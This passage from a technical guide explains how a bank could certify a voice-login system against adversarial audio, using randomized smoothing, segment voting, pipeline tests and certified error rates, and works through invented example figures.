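for an acceptance, and the reverse difference for a rejection. With s̄ = 0.60 and τ = 0.40, R is 0.32σ. The vote gives a radius seven times as large if 99% of the copies pass, so it is the better choice when the customer clears the threshold reliably.

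Wu and colleagues tested a defence that is nearly the same as the averaging rule. It could have come with a certificate if it had used Gaussian noise and enough copies, and had left the original recording out of the average. No published work appears to have measured either version on speaker verification.

### Say what the radius measures

A radius applies to whatever the system adds noise to. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* compares adding noise to the waveform, adding it to log-energy features, and adding it to the waveform and then clipping or rescaling the result. The experiments used one-second spoken keywords from the Speech Commands collection and five-second environmental sounds from ESC-50, with 10,000 noisy copies per clip.

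The table gives the waveform results at the lowest and highest noise settings. "Certified" is the share of clips that the system classified correctly with a radius above zero. The last column shows how much quieter the certified perturbation is than the sound.

| Sounds | σ | Certified | Median radius | Signal-to-noise ratio at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.0080 | 84.0 dB |
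| Keywords | 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.0640 | 65.9 dB |
| Environmental | 0.0025 | 68.70% | 0.0080 | 91.0 dB |
| Environmental | 0.02 | 65.53% | 0.0640 | 72.9 dB |

The median radii are the same for both collections because they equal the 3.2σ ceiling. For at least half the clips, every noisy copy got the same answer, so these medians depend only on σ and the number of copies. The seven-decibel difference between the collections comes entirely from clip length. The software had scaled every clip to the same average power, so a clip five times as long has five times the energy.

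Adding noise to the features certified 68.42% of the environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, compared with 65.53% for adding it to the waveform. For keywords, it certified slightly fewer, 91.59% compared with 92.10%. These figures don't show which choice is safer, because one certificate covers changes to the features and the other covers changes to the waveform. A bank worried about sound reaching the microphone should add the noise to the waveform.

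Clipping the noisy waveform to the range −1 to 1 lowered the certified share from 92.25% to 80.05% for keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental sounds, both at σ = 0.0025. Clipping also made the total change to each clip 231 to 272 times as large as the noise alone, and peak normalization made it about 351 times as large. Rescaling to the clean clip's average power kept the total change almost the same size as the noise.

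The ratios are large mostly because of how the clips were scaled. The clips had a root-mean-square level of 1, so clipping at ±1 cut off much of the sound even without noise. The figure for peak normalization also doesn't fit the formula in the paper, which restores the clean clip's peak and would change very little. The figure would fit software that scaled every peak to 1.

None of this processing invalidates the certificate. If the system always clips after adding noise, clipping is part of the classifier, and the radius still applies to changes in the original waveform. It would be an error to certify a system with clipping and deploy one without it, or the reverse. A fixed gain with enough headroom avoids the problem.

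### Certified noise is much fainter than attack noise

The system adds noise far stronger than the perturbation it certifies. The noise has a norm of about σ√d over d samples, while the certified radius stays near 3.2σ however long the recording is. The gap is 32 decibels for one second of audio and 45 decibels for 20 seconds.

The next table gives the signal-to-noise ratios at which the model would have to recognise the speaker. These are illustrative calculations, which assume that the model gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies.

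| Perturbation to be certified | 1-second input | 3-second input | 20-second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dB below the speech | 28 dB | 23 dB | 15 dB |
| 50 dB below | 18 dB | 13 dB | 5 dB |
| 40 dB below | 8 dB | 3 dB | −5 dB |
| 30 dB below | −2 dB | −7 dB | −15 dB |

The perturbations that Bai and colleagues describe are often a little more than 30 decibels below the speech. To certify a 20-second recording against perturbations that large, the system would have to add noise about 15 decibels louder than the speech. Probably no network could verify a speaker from a recording that noisy. Certifying against perturbations 60 decibels below the speech looks feasible.

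The comparison is just as unfavourable in a study of speech-to-speech dialogue models, which listen and talk at the same time. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) attacked such a model with sound kept below the masking threshold, the level under which the speech hides other sounds from a listener. At the threshold, an attacker with full access to the model forced a chosen response in 91.7% of trials. Training the model with shaped noise cut this to 8.3% in experiments, but the method doesn't guarantee robustness.

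To get a guarantee, they added noise to the model's internal representation of the speech and took a vote over 1,000 noisy copies. The largest possible radius was 0.616, and they certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5. They estimate that the certificate corresponds to sound about 26 decibels below the masking threshold, while their attacks ranged from 20 decibels below the threshold up to the threshold itself. The certified sound therefore has about half the amplitude of their faintest attack and a twentieth that of their loudest.

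Even the 26-decibel figure isn't proven. Converting a radius in the internal representation to one in the waveform requires a limit on how strongly the encoder can amplify a change. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated that limit from 10,000 speech segments and call the conversion heuristic. They also measure decibels relative to the masking threshold, so their figures can't be compared directly with the ratios in the table.

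In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use random noise to prove that an attack will succeed. The attacker looks for a random distribution of altered inputs centred on x′, rather than a single altered input. He queries the model with samples from this distribution, seeing only its final answers, until he can show with high confidence that at least a chosen share of the distribution fools the model. The experiments include speaker verification on LibriSpeech, a collection of read English, and the team reports similar behaviour for audio and images.

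Such an attack can be measured by the average distance from the original to the sampled images or by the distance from the original to the centre of the cloud they form, x′. Only the distance to x′ can be compared with a certified radius. On CIFAR-10 images, with a noise level of 0.25 and a 90% success requirement, the sampled images were 12.95 from the original on average, but x′ was only 2.34 away. Most of the larger distance is random noise. If the model misclassifies most of the cloud, a smoothed classifier using the same noise is wrong at x′. So if that classifier was right about the original, x′ must lie outside the certified radius.

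The same distinction applies to audio, although these image distances have no audio equivalent. For three seconds of audio and σ = 0.01, the random noise alone has a norm of about 2.2, while the certified radius is at most 0.032. Comparing that radius with the full size of a sampled attack would make the certificate look nearly 70 times too small.

Hong and colleagues also found that adding random noise to each input as a defence barely affected their attack, which still succeeded 93% to 99% of the time on average across three image collections. The added noise only widened the attacker's cloud. Adding noise to a login therefore isn't enough without the vote over many copies and the proof.

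Korzh and colleagues found that their models withstood larger perturbations than they could certify, though they note that stronger attacks exist than those they tried.

### Add up the radii of the segments

A bank can apply randomized smoothing to each segment and combine the results. It adds noise to one segment at a time and polls the noisy copies, which gives the segment's vote and a certified radius R_i. To flip that vote, an attacker must add a perturbation of norm at least R_i within that segment.

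Let q be the number of votes that he has to flip. For a caller with a accept votes and a requirement of t, q is a − t + 1. The segments don't overlap, so the squared norm of the whole perturbation is the sum of the squared norms in each segment. The cheapest successful attack flips the q accept votes with the smallest radii, so the decision is safe against any perturbation with a norm below

R = √(R₍₁₎² + R₍₂₎² + … + R₍q₎²),

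where R₍₁₎ is the smallest radius among the accept votes, R₍₂₎ the next smallest, and so on. For a rejection, q is t − a and the radii are those of the reject votes. This follows the idea from Hammoudeh and Lowd of adding up the cheapest changes until the result would flip, but with squared norms.

Many attacks instead limit the largest change to any one sample. An attacker can then use the full limit in every segment at once, so the changes to different segments don't need to be added up. The decision is safe as long as the limit is below the q-th smallest per-sample radius. A segment of s samples with Euclidean radius R_i has a per-sample radius of at least R_i/√s, because changing all s samples by that amount produces a Euclidean norm of R_i.

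The 20-second login has ten two-second segments, eight accept votes and t = 6, so the attacker must flip three votes. Suppose σ is 0.01 and the noisy copies give these invented results for the eight accepting segments.

| Copies accepted, at least | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.0309 | 0.0288 | 0.0233 | 0.0205 | 0.0188 | 0.0164 | 0.0128 | 0.0084 |

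The three smallest radii combine to √(0.0084² + 0.0128² + 0.0164²), or 0.0225. If the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.05, this covers noise at least 62 decibels below the speech. The third-smallest radius, 0.0164, gives a per-sample limit of 0.000092, or three 16-bit steps. Spreading the total radius of 0.0225 over all 320,000 samples would certify only 1.3 steps, so the bank should calculate the two limits separately.

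The three-step certificate would not cover the weaker attack by Wu and colleagues, which had a bound of 5, if their amplitude scale counts 16-bit steps. Covering it would require radii near the ceiling for six of the eight segments, which would raise the limit to almost six steps. The network would then have to accept nearly every noisy copy of those six two-second segments, with noise only 14 decibels below the speech.

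An alternative is to smooth the full recording at once. With the same σ and 10,000 copies that all agree, this gives a total radius of 0.032, which is larger than the 0.0225 in the example, but the per-sample limit is less than two steps. Segments do best when all ten vote to accept with radii at the ceiling and the attacker must flip five. The total radius is then 0.072, and the per-sample limit is almost six steps.

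Korzh and colleagues say that a certificate against a per-sample limit seems bound to weaken as recordings get longer. Splitting makes the certified limit depend on the length of a segment instead of the whole recording, provided enough segments still win their votes. The one-second column in the earlier table then applies to a 20-second call cut into one-second segments, with the perturbation's level measured by its largest sample. But a full recording contains more evidence about the speaker, so its noisy copies are more likely to agree than a segment's. Only a test on real voices could show which approach certifies more logins.

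The combined rule can also cover a burst and faint noise together. A burst that touches k segments can flip up to k votes, whatever its volume, so the attacker may need to flip only q − k more. The bank therefore adds up the q − k smallest squared radii, or takes the (q − k)-th smallest per-sample radius. With q = 3 and k = 2, the example is safe against a half-second burst plus noise elsewhere with a norm below 0.0084. This would cover a customer whose recording contains a slammed door and line noise, if the line noise is faint enough.

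### Allow for sampling error

Each radius relies on an estimate that can be wrong with probability α. Across ten segments, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 10α, or 1% when α is 0.001. To keep this chance within 0.1%, the bank can use α = 0.0001 for each segment, which lowers the ceiling only from 3.20σ to 3.11σ.

The bank must draw fresh noise for every call. The earlier advice to use a fixed seed doesn't apply here, because the certificate concerns the vote over unlimited copies, which is fixed by the segment's samples. The random copies only estimate that vote. An attacker who knew the seed could adjust his audio to fool the particular copies the bank would draw, and the confidence bound would no longer hold.

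Even when the certificate is correct, random sampling at login can change a segment's result. A perturbation just inside the radius might leave 50.1% of a segment's copies voting to accept, and a new sample of 10,000 could easily have a majority voting to reject. The bank can make this unlikely by subtracting 0.05σ from every radius. At least 52% of the attacked segment's copies would then be expected to vote to accept, and a sample of 10,000 would fail to produce a majority for accepting about three times in 100,000. In the example, the total radius falls from 0.0225 to 0.0217.

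The main drawback is computing time. With ten segments and 10,000 copies of each, the system must process about 55 hours of audio for one login. Korzh and colleagues, who used up to 100,000 copies of three-second recordings, report computing times of about 30 seconds for Pyannote and 120 seconds for ECAPA-TDNN. Few callers would wait that long, though a bank could compute the certificate after the call. Using 1,000 copies per segment, with α = 0.001, cuts the computation to a tenth but lowers the largest radius that can be certified to 2.46σ.

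### Three related methods from other fields

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also splits the input because smoothing works worse on large inputs. It downsamples an image into two smaller images, smooths each separately and combines the results into one radius for the original. Each small image still shows the whole scene, whereas a segment contains only part of the speech. The closest audio version would give one model the odd-numbered samples and another the even-numbered ones, but any burst longer than one sample would reach both models.

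*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) covers models that process a continuous stream through a fixed-length window, and its experiments include speech detection. Its guarantee applies to average performance over the whole stream, so some individual decisions can still be wrong. That would suit a device that listens all day, but a bank needs a guarantee for each login.

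*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) adds noise to a whole image, divides the pixels into groups and averages the noisy values within each group, which makes the image easier to recognise. Despite its name, the method differs from the segment method because a single classifier judges the whole image, with no separate votes. It gives no protection against an attacker who can replace one part of the input completely.

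## Test the system and report the guarantee

The proofs so far cover the method but not the software a bank runs, where a programming error can break the guarantee without any visible sign. Such errors are common in differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to a calculation to provably limit what its output reveals about any one person. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations of the privacy guarantees.

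Their main test, which suits audio well, runs a program on two datasets that differ in one person's record and reuses the noisy outputs of the first run in the second. Every value that shouldn't depend directly on that record must then be identical in both runs, and the first one that differs shows where the leak is. For a segment vote, the equivalent test changes one segment and compares the other segments' scores before and after.

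### Change one segment and compare the rest

Using the 20-second login with ten segments, the bank can run the checks in this order.

1. Score an unaltered recording twice and confirm that all ten scores match to the last digit. If they don't, look for an unfixed random seed, or for rounding that depends on how many segments the server processes together.

2. Replace the first segment with silence and compare the other nine scores with the originals. Do the same with loud noise, then with full-scale clicks on the segment's first and last samples.

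3. Repeat this for every position. Each original recording yields 30 altered ones and 270 comparisons.

4. Repeat everything on the complete deployed pipeline, from the phone's microphone samples to the server's scores, while the server handles other calls.

5. Slide a burst of the longest allowed length along the recording, with extra starting points near the boundaries, and confirm that it never changes more than k scores.

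The three replacements reveal different faults. Clicks reveal peak normalization and frames that cross a segment boundary, noise reveals averages taken over the full recording, and silence reveals software that removes pauses before splitting. The fourth step can catch codecs, gain control and batch effects that a test of the network alone would miss. At least some of the test recordings should be quiet, because a click can't raise a peak that is already at full scale.

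The bank should compare scores rather than votes, because a leak too small to flip a vote in the test recordings may still flip one in a real login. If the bank can't remove rounding differences but can prove a limit on them, it can count only votes that clear the threshold by more than that limit.

Passing these checks is not a proof, because the test tries only three of a segment's possible contents. For example, a noise filter that switches on only when it detects music would probably pass. The proof has to come from reading the code, which is easier if every segment runs in its own process. The test is still worth repeating after each software update, and the bank can check the test itself by turning on peak normalization and confirming that the test fails.

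### Worst-case error rates

Once the segments pass, the bank can measure how much the guarantee is worth on real voices. It needs a test set of genuine logins and impostor attempts. With a as the number of accept votes and t as the number required, the two rates are:

certified false rejection at k = share of genuine logins with a − k < t

certified false acceptance at k = share of impostor attempts with a + k ≥ t

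At k = 0, these are the ordinary error rates. At higher k, they are upper limits on the error rates that any attack on k segments could cause in this test set. The false acceptance figure applies to an impostor who speaks in his own voice while a burst alters part of the recording. It doesn't cover a caller who controls all ten segments.

Suppose 200 genuine logins and 1,000 impostor attempts give these invented vote counts.

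| Accept votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine logins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 26 | 52 | 96 |
| Impostor attempts | 790 | 118 | 48 | 23 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With t = 6 and k = 2, a genuine login needs eight votes to be safe. Twenty-six genuine logins have fewer, so the certified false rejection rate is 13%. Twenty-one impostors have at least four votes, so the certified false acceptance rate is 2.1%. The next table adds a 95% upper limit for each rate.

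| k | Certified false rejection | Upper limit | Certified false acceptance | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 10.7% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 26.0% | 31.6% | 4.4% | 5.6% |

The limits come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the true error rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of showing so few errors. They matter most when errors are rare. Three false acceptances in 1,000 attempts give a measured rate of 0.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be more than twice that. If a test of n attempts shows no errors, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The bank would therefore need about 30,000 attempts without a false acceptance to support NIST's figure of one in 10,000.

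This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the same people appear many times, the bank should resample speakers instead, as it did when choosing the segment length.

### Attack the vote with full knowledge of it

The certified rates are an upper bound on an attacker's success. Running an actual attack shows how much damage is possible and can also expose mistakes that the independence test missed.

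The tester should know the network, the template, the threshold, the segment boundaries and the voting rule, and should use the whole budget. For k = 2, the budget allows a two-second burst at any volume.

To get a customer with seven votes rejected, the attacker has to flip two neighbouring segments that both vote to accept. He starts with the pair whose scores are closest to the threshold, places the burst across their boundary, and adjusts its samples step by step to lower both scores. Because the segments are independent, he can work on each side of the boundary separately and stop on each side once its vote flips. He then tries other pairs, other ways of dividing the burst between the two segments, and many random starting points. Silence and a stranger's speech are also worth trying. To get an impostor accepted, he targets segments that vote to reject, and he can paste in the customer's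 own speech.

The bank should compare the results recording by recording. If the attack changes even one certified decision, the code or an assumption is wrong, even if the total success rate is well below the certified bound.

Before blaming the code, the tester should check that the altered recording is within the budget. Saving it as an MP3, for instance, would change samples outside the burst. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks. Earlier contests allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so both tools could count as correct when one proved a property and another "disproved" it. In 2026 the organisers checked the inputs with no tolerance and ran them in one fixed software environment.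 They call this a compromise, since rounding can still decide cases very close to a boundary. The bank should confirm every successful attack by rerunning it on the software it has deployed.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a training method with a published proof of differential privacy, and their attack exceeded the proven bound. Under the claimed guarantee, someone trying to tell whether a particular image was in the training data could make at most about 1.23 correct detections for every false alarm. The team trained 100,000 networks with the image and 100,000 without it, and got 4,922 correct detections and 174 false alarms, a ratio of 28. The code had wrongly divided the noise by the number of images in a batch. The team adds that a failed attack with that image would not have confirmed the guarantee.

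### When the attack falls short of the bound

A large gap can mean that the certificate is loose or that the attack is weak. In the example, two simple attacks help tell these two causes apart.

A two-second burst that lines up with a segment replaces it completely, so the tester can remove one accept vote by using silence, or add one by using a snippet of the customer's voice that passes on its own. The tester should therefore be able to reach at least the rates for k = 1, which are 7% false rejections and 0.9% false acceptances. A more elaborate attack that produces lower error rates than these is badly designed.

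A tester who instead replaces two neighbouring segments completely can flip both votes and reach the full 13% and 2.1%. This takes four seconds of altered audio, more than the two-second burst allows, but the certificate covers any change confined to two segments, so it is tight for that wider budget. For the two-second burst, the real worst case lies between the two sets of figures, and a better attack can only raise the lower set.

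Even a very strong attack can miss a real failure. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers on inputs they had planted. They kept 206 of these inputs that strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, had failed to find. Three established verification tools then wrongly reported proofs that some of the networks had no such failures. Two of the tools shared a library that mishandled one kind of pooling layer.

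Small violations are also easy to miss. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) describes a program that leaked about twice as much as claimed on the usual privacy scale, and notes that only an audit that measures the leak closely can catch such a fault. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), one auditing method detected a violation when the true value was 1.57 and the claimed value was 1.27, while another missed a violation even at 2.17.

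### Voting or slicing without a proof

Two published defences for speaker verification resemble the segment vote but provide no robustness guarantee. In "Voting for the right answer", Wu and colleagues average the scores of a recording and its noisy copies.

The defence worked well against an attacker who didn't know about it. With 50 copies, a noise setting of 60 and the stronger attack bound of 10, false acceptances fell from 89.38% to 9.43% and false rejections from 91.94% to 21.77%. Doubling the noise cut these to 3.6% and 16.67%, but the system then rejected 8.12% of genuine speakers even without an attack. Most of the benefit came from roughly the first ten copies. In a smaller test with five copies, an attacker who knew about the defence raised false rejections from 24.68% to 27.75%.

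Every copy contains the attacker's whole perturbation, so he can influence all 51 scores at once, and using more copies doesn't prevent this. A proof of robustness would have to come from randomized smoothing instead.

*VoiceDefense* (Kan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cuts the recording into segments and scores each one against the speaker, but it uses the scores to detect attacks, because the scores of genuine and adversarial recordings are distributed differently. The best AUC was 0.9624, which means the detector would rank a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random genuine one about 96% of the time.

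A detector with that figure could still miss many attacks. For example, if the suspicion scores for genuine logins and attacks followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector that flagged 1% of genuine logins would catch only about 58% of attacks. Splitting the audio also doesn't limit the attacker to altering a few segments, so someone who knew the detector could try to make all the segment scores look genuine.

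### A guarantee for the average recording

Noise-based certificates take thousands of model runs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces them with an approximation called a proxy certificate, which needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

They first run the expensive certificate on 200 to 500 ordinary inputs. The proxy looks at one noisy copy of an input and approves the decision if the model's confidence is above a threshold. They set the threshold high enough that the proxy rarely approves inputs the expensive certificate couldn't certify, with an allowance for what an attacker could do to the confidence. The result is that, on average over future inputs,

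P(the attack changed the decision and the proxy approved it) ≤ α,

for any attack within the budget. They mostly use α = 5%.

On ImageNet photographs, ordinary randomized smoothing certified 70.06% of inputs with 2,000 model runs each. The proxy approved 56.11% with 51 runs each, 50 of them used to choose the label, and had a measured false approval rate of 2.29%. When the system used the compute-heavy certificate for inputs that the proxy rejected, it approved 72.35% and needed 829 runs per input on average. In one test the false approval rate reached 5.79%, which is consistent with the guarantee because the guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration inputs.

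The 5% is a share of all inputs, including those the proxy doesn't approve. With 56.11% approved, as many as 8.9% of the approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate for any particular customer. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the error rate can exceed α for some groups, and they assume that an attacker can't choose which clean inputs the system receives. An attacker who targets one customer whose voice the proxy handles badly could therefore succeed far more often than average.

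The proxy experiments used images and text, not speech. A bank could reasonably use a proxy to monitor its system, one of the proposed uses, but it shouldn't describe an approved login as certified. The segment vote doesn't need a proxy because its certificate requires no model runs beyond the ten that produce the votes.

### An example report

The report below uses the invented test results from this section. A bank that also certifies its system against faint noise would add the noise level, the number of copies, the permitted error probability and the radius to the report.

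| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack budget | One stretch of up to 32,000 consecutive samples (two seconds, including echoes), anywhere in the recording, replaced with any values. All other samples and the recording's length stay the same. |
| Not covered | Several bursts, noise throughout the recording, insertions and deletions, cloned or replayed voices, callers who control the whole recording, corrupted templates |
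| Segments | 320,000 samples at 16 kHz, split into ten disjoint two-second segments; k = 2 |
| Decision rule | Accept if at least six segments score 0.40 or more. A silent segment counts as a missing accept vote. |
| Certificate | Acceptances with eight to ten votes; rejections with zero to three |
| Preprocessing | The app turns gain control off and sends lossless audio. The server splits the waveform first, then computes features and subtracts their mean within each segment. It doesn't remove silence or normalize loudness. |
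| Test data | 200 genuine logins, one per customer, and 1,000 attempts by 1,000 other speakers, five against each customer. None of these people's recordings served for training or for choosing settings. |
| Clean errors | False rejection 3.5% (upper limit 6.5%); false acceptance 0.3% (upper limit 0.8%) |
| Certified errors at k = 2 | False rejection 13.0% (upper limit 17.6%); false acceptance 2.1% (upper limit 3.0%) |
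| Uncertainty | 95% upper limits by the Clopper–Pearson method, ignoring any correlation between the five attempts against each customer |
| Independence test | 6,000 altered versions of the genuine logins through the deployed pipeline; 54,000 scores compared, with no differences. No burst changed more than two scores. |
| Attack with full knowledge | Two-second burst: false rejection 9.5%, false acceptance 1.3%. No certified decision changed. |
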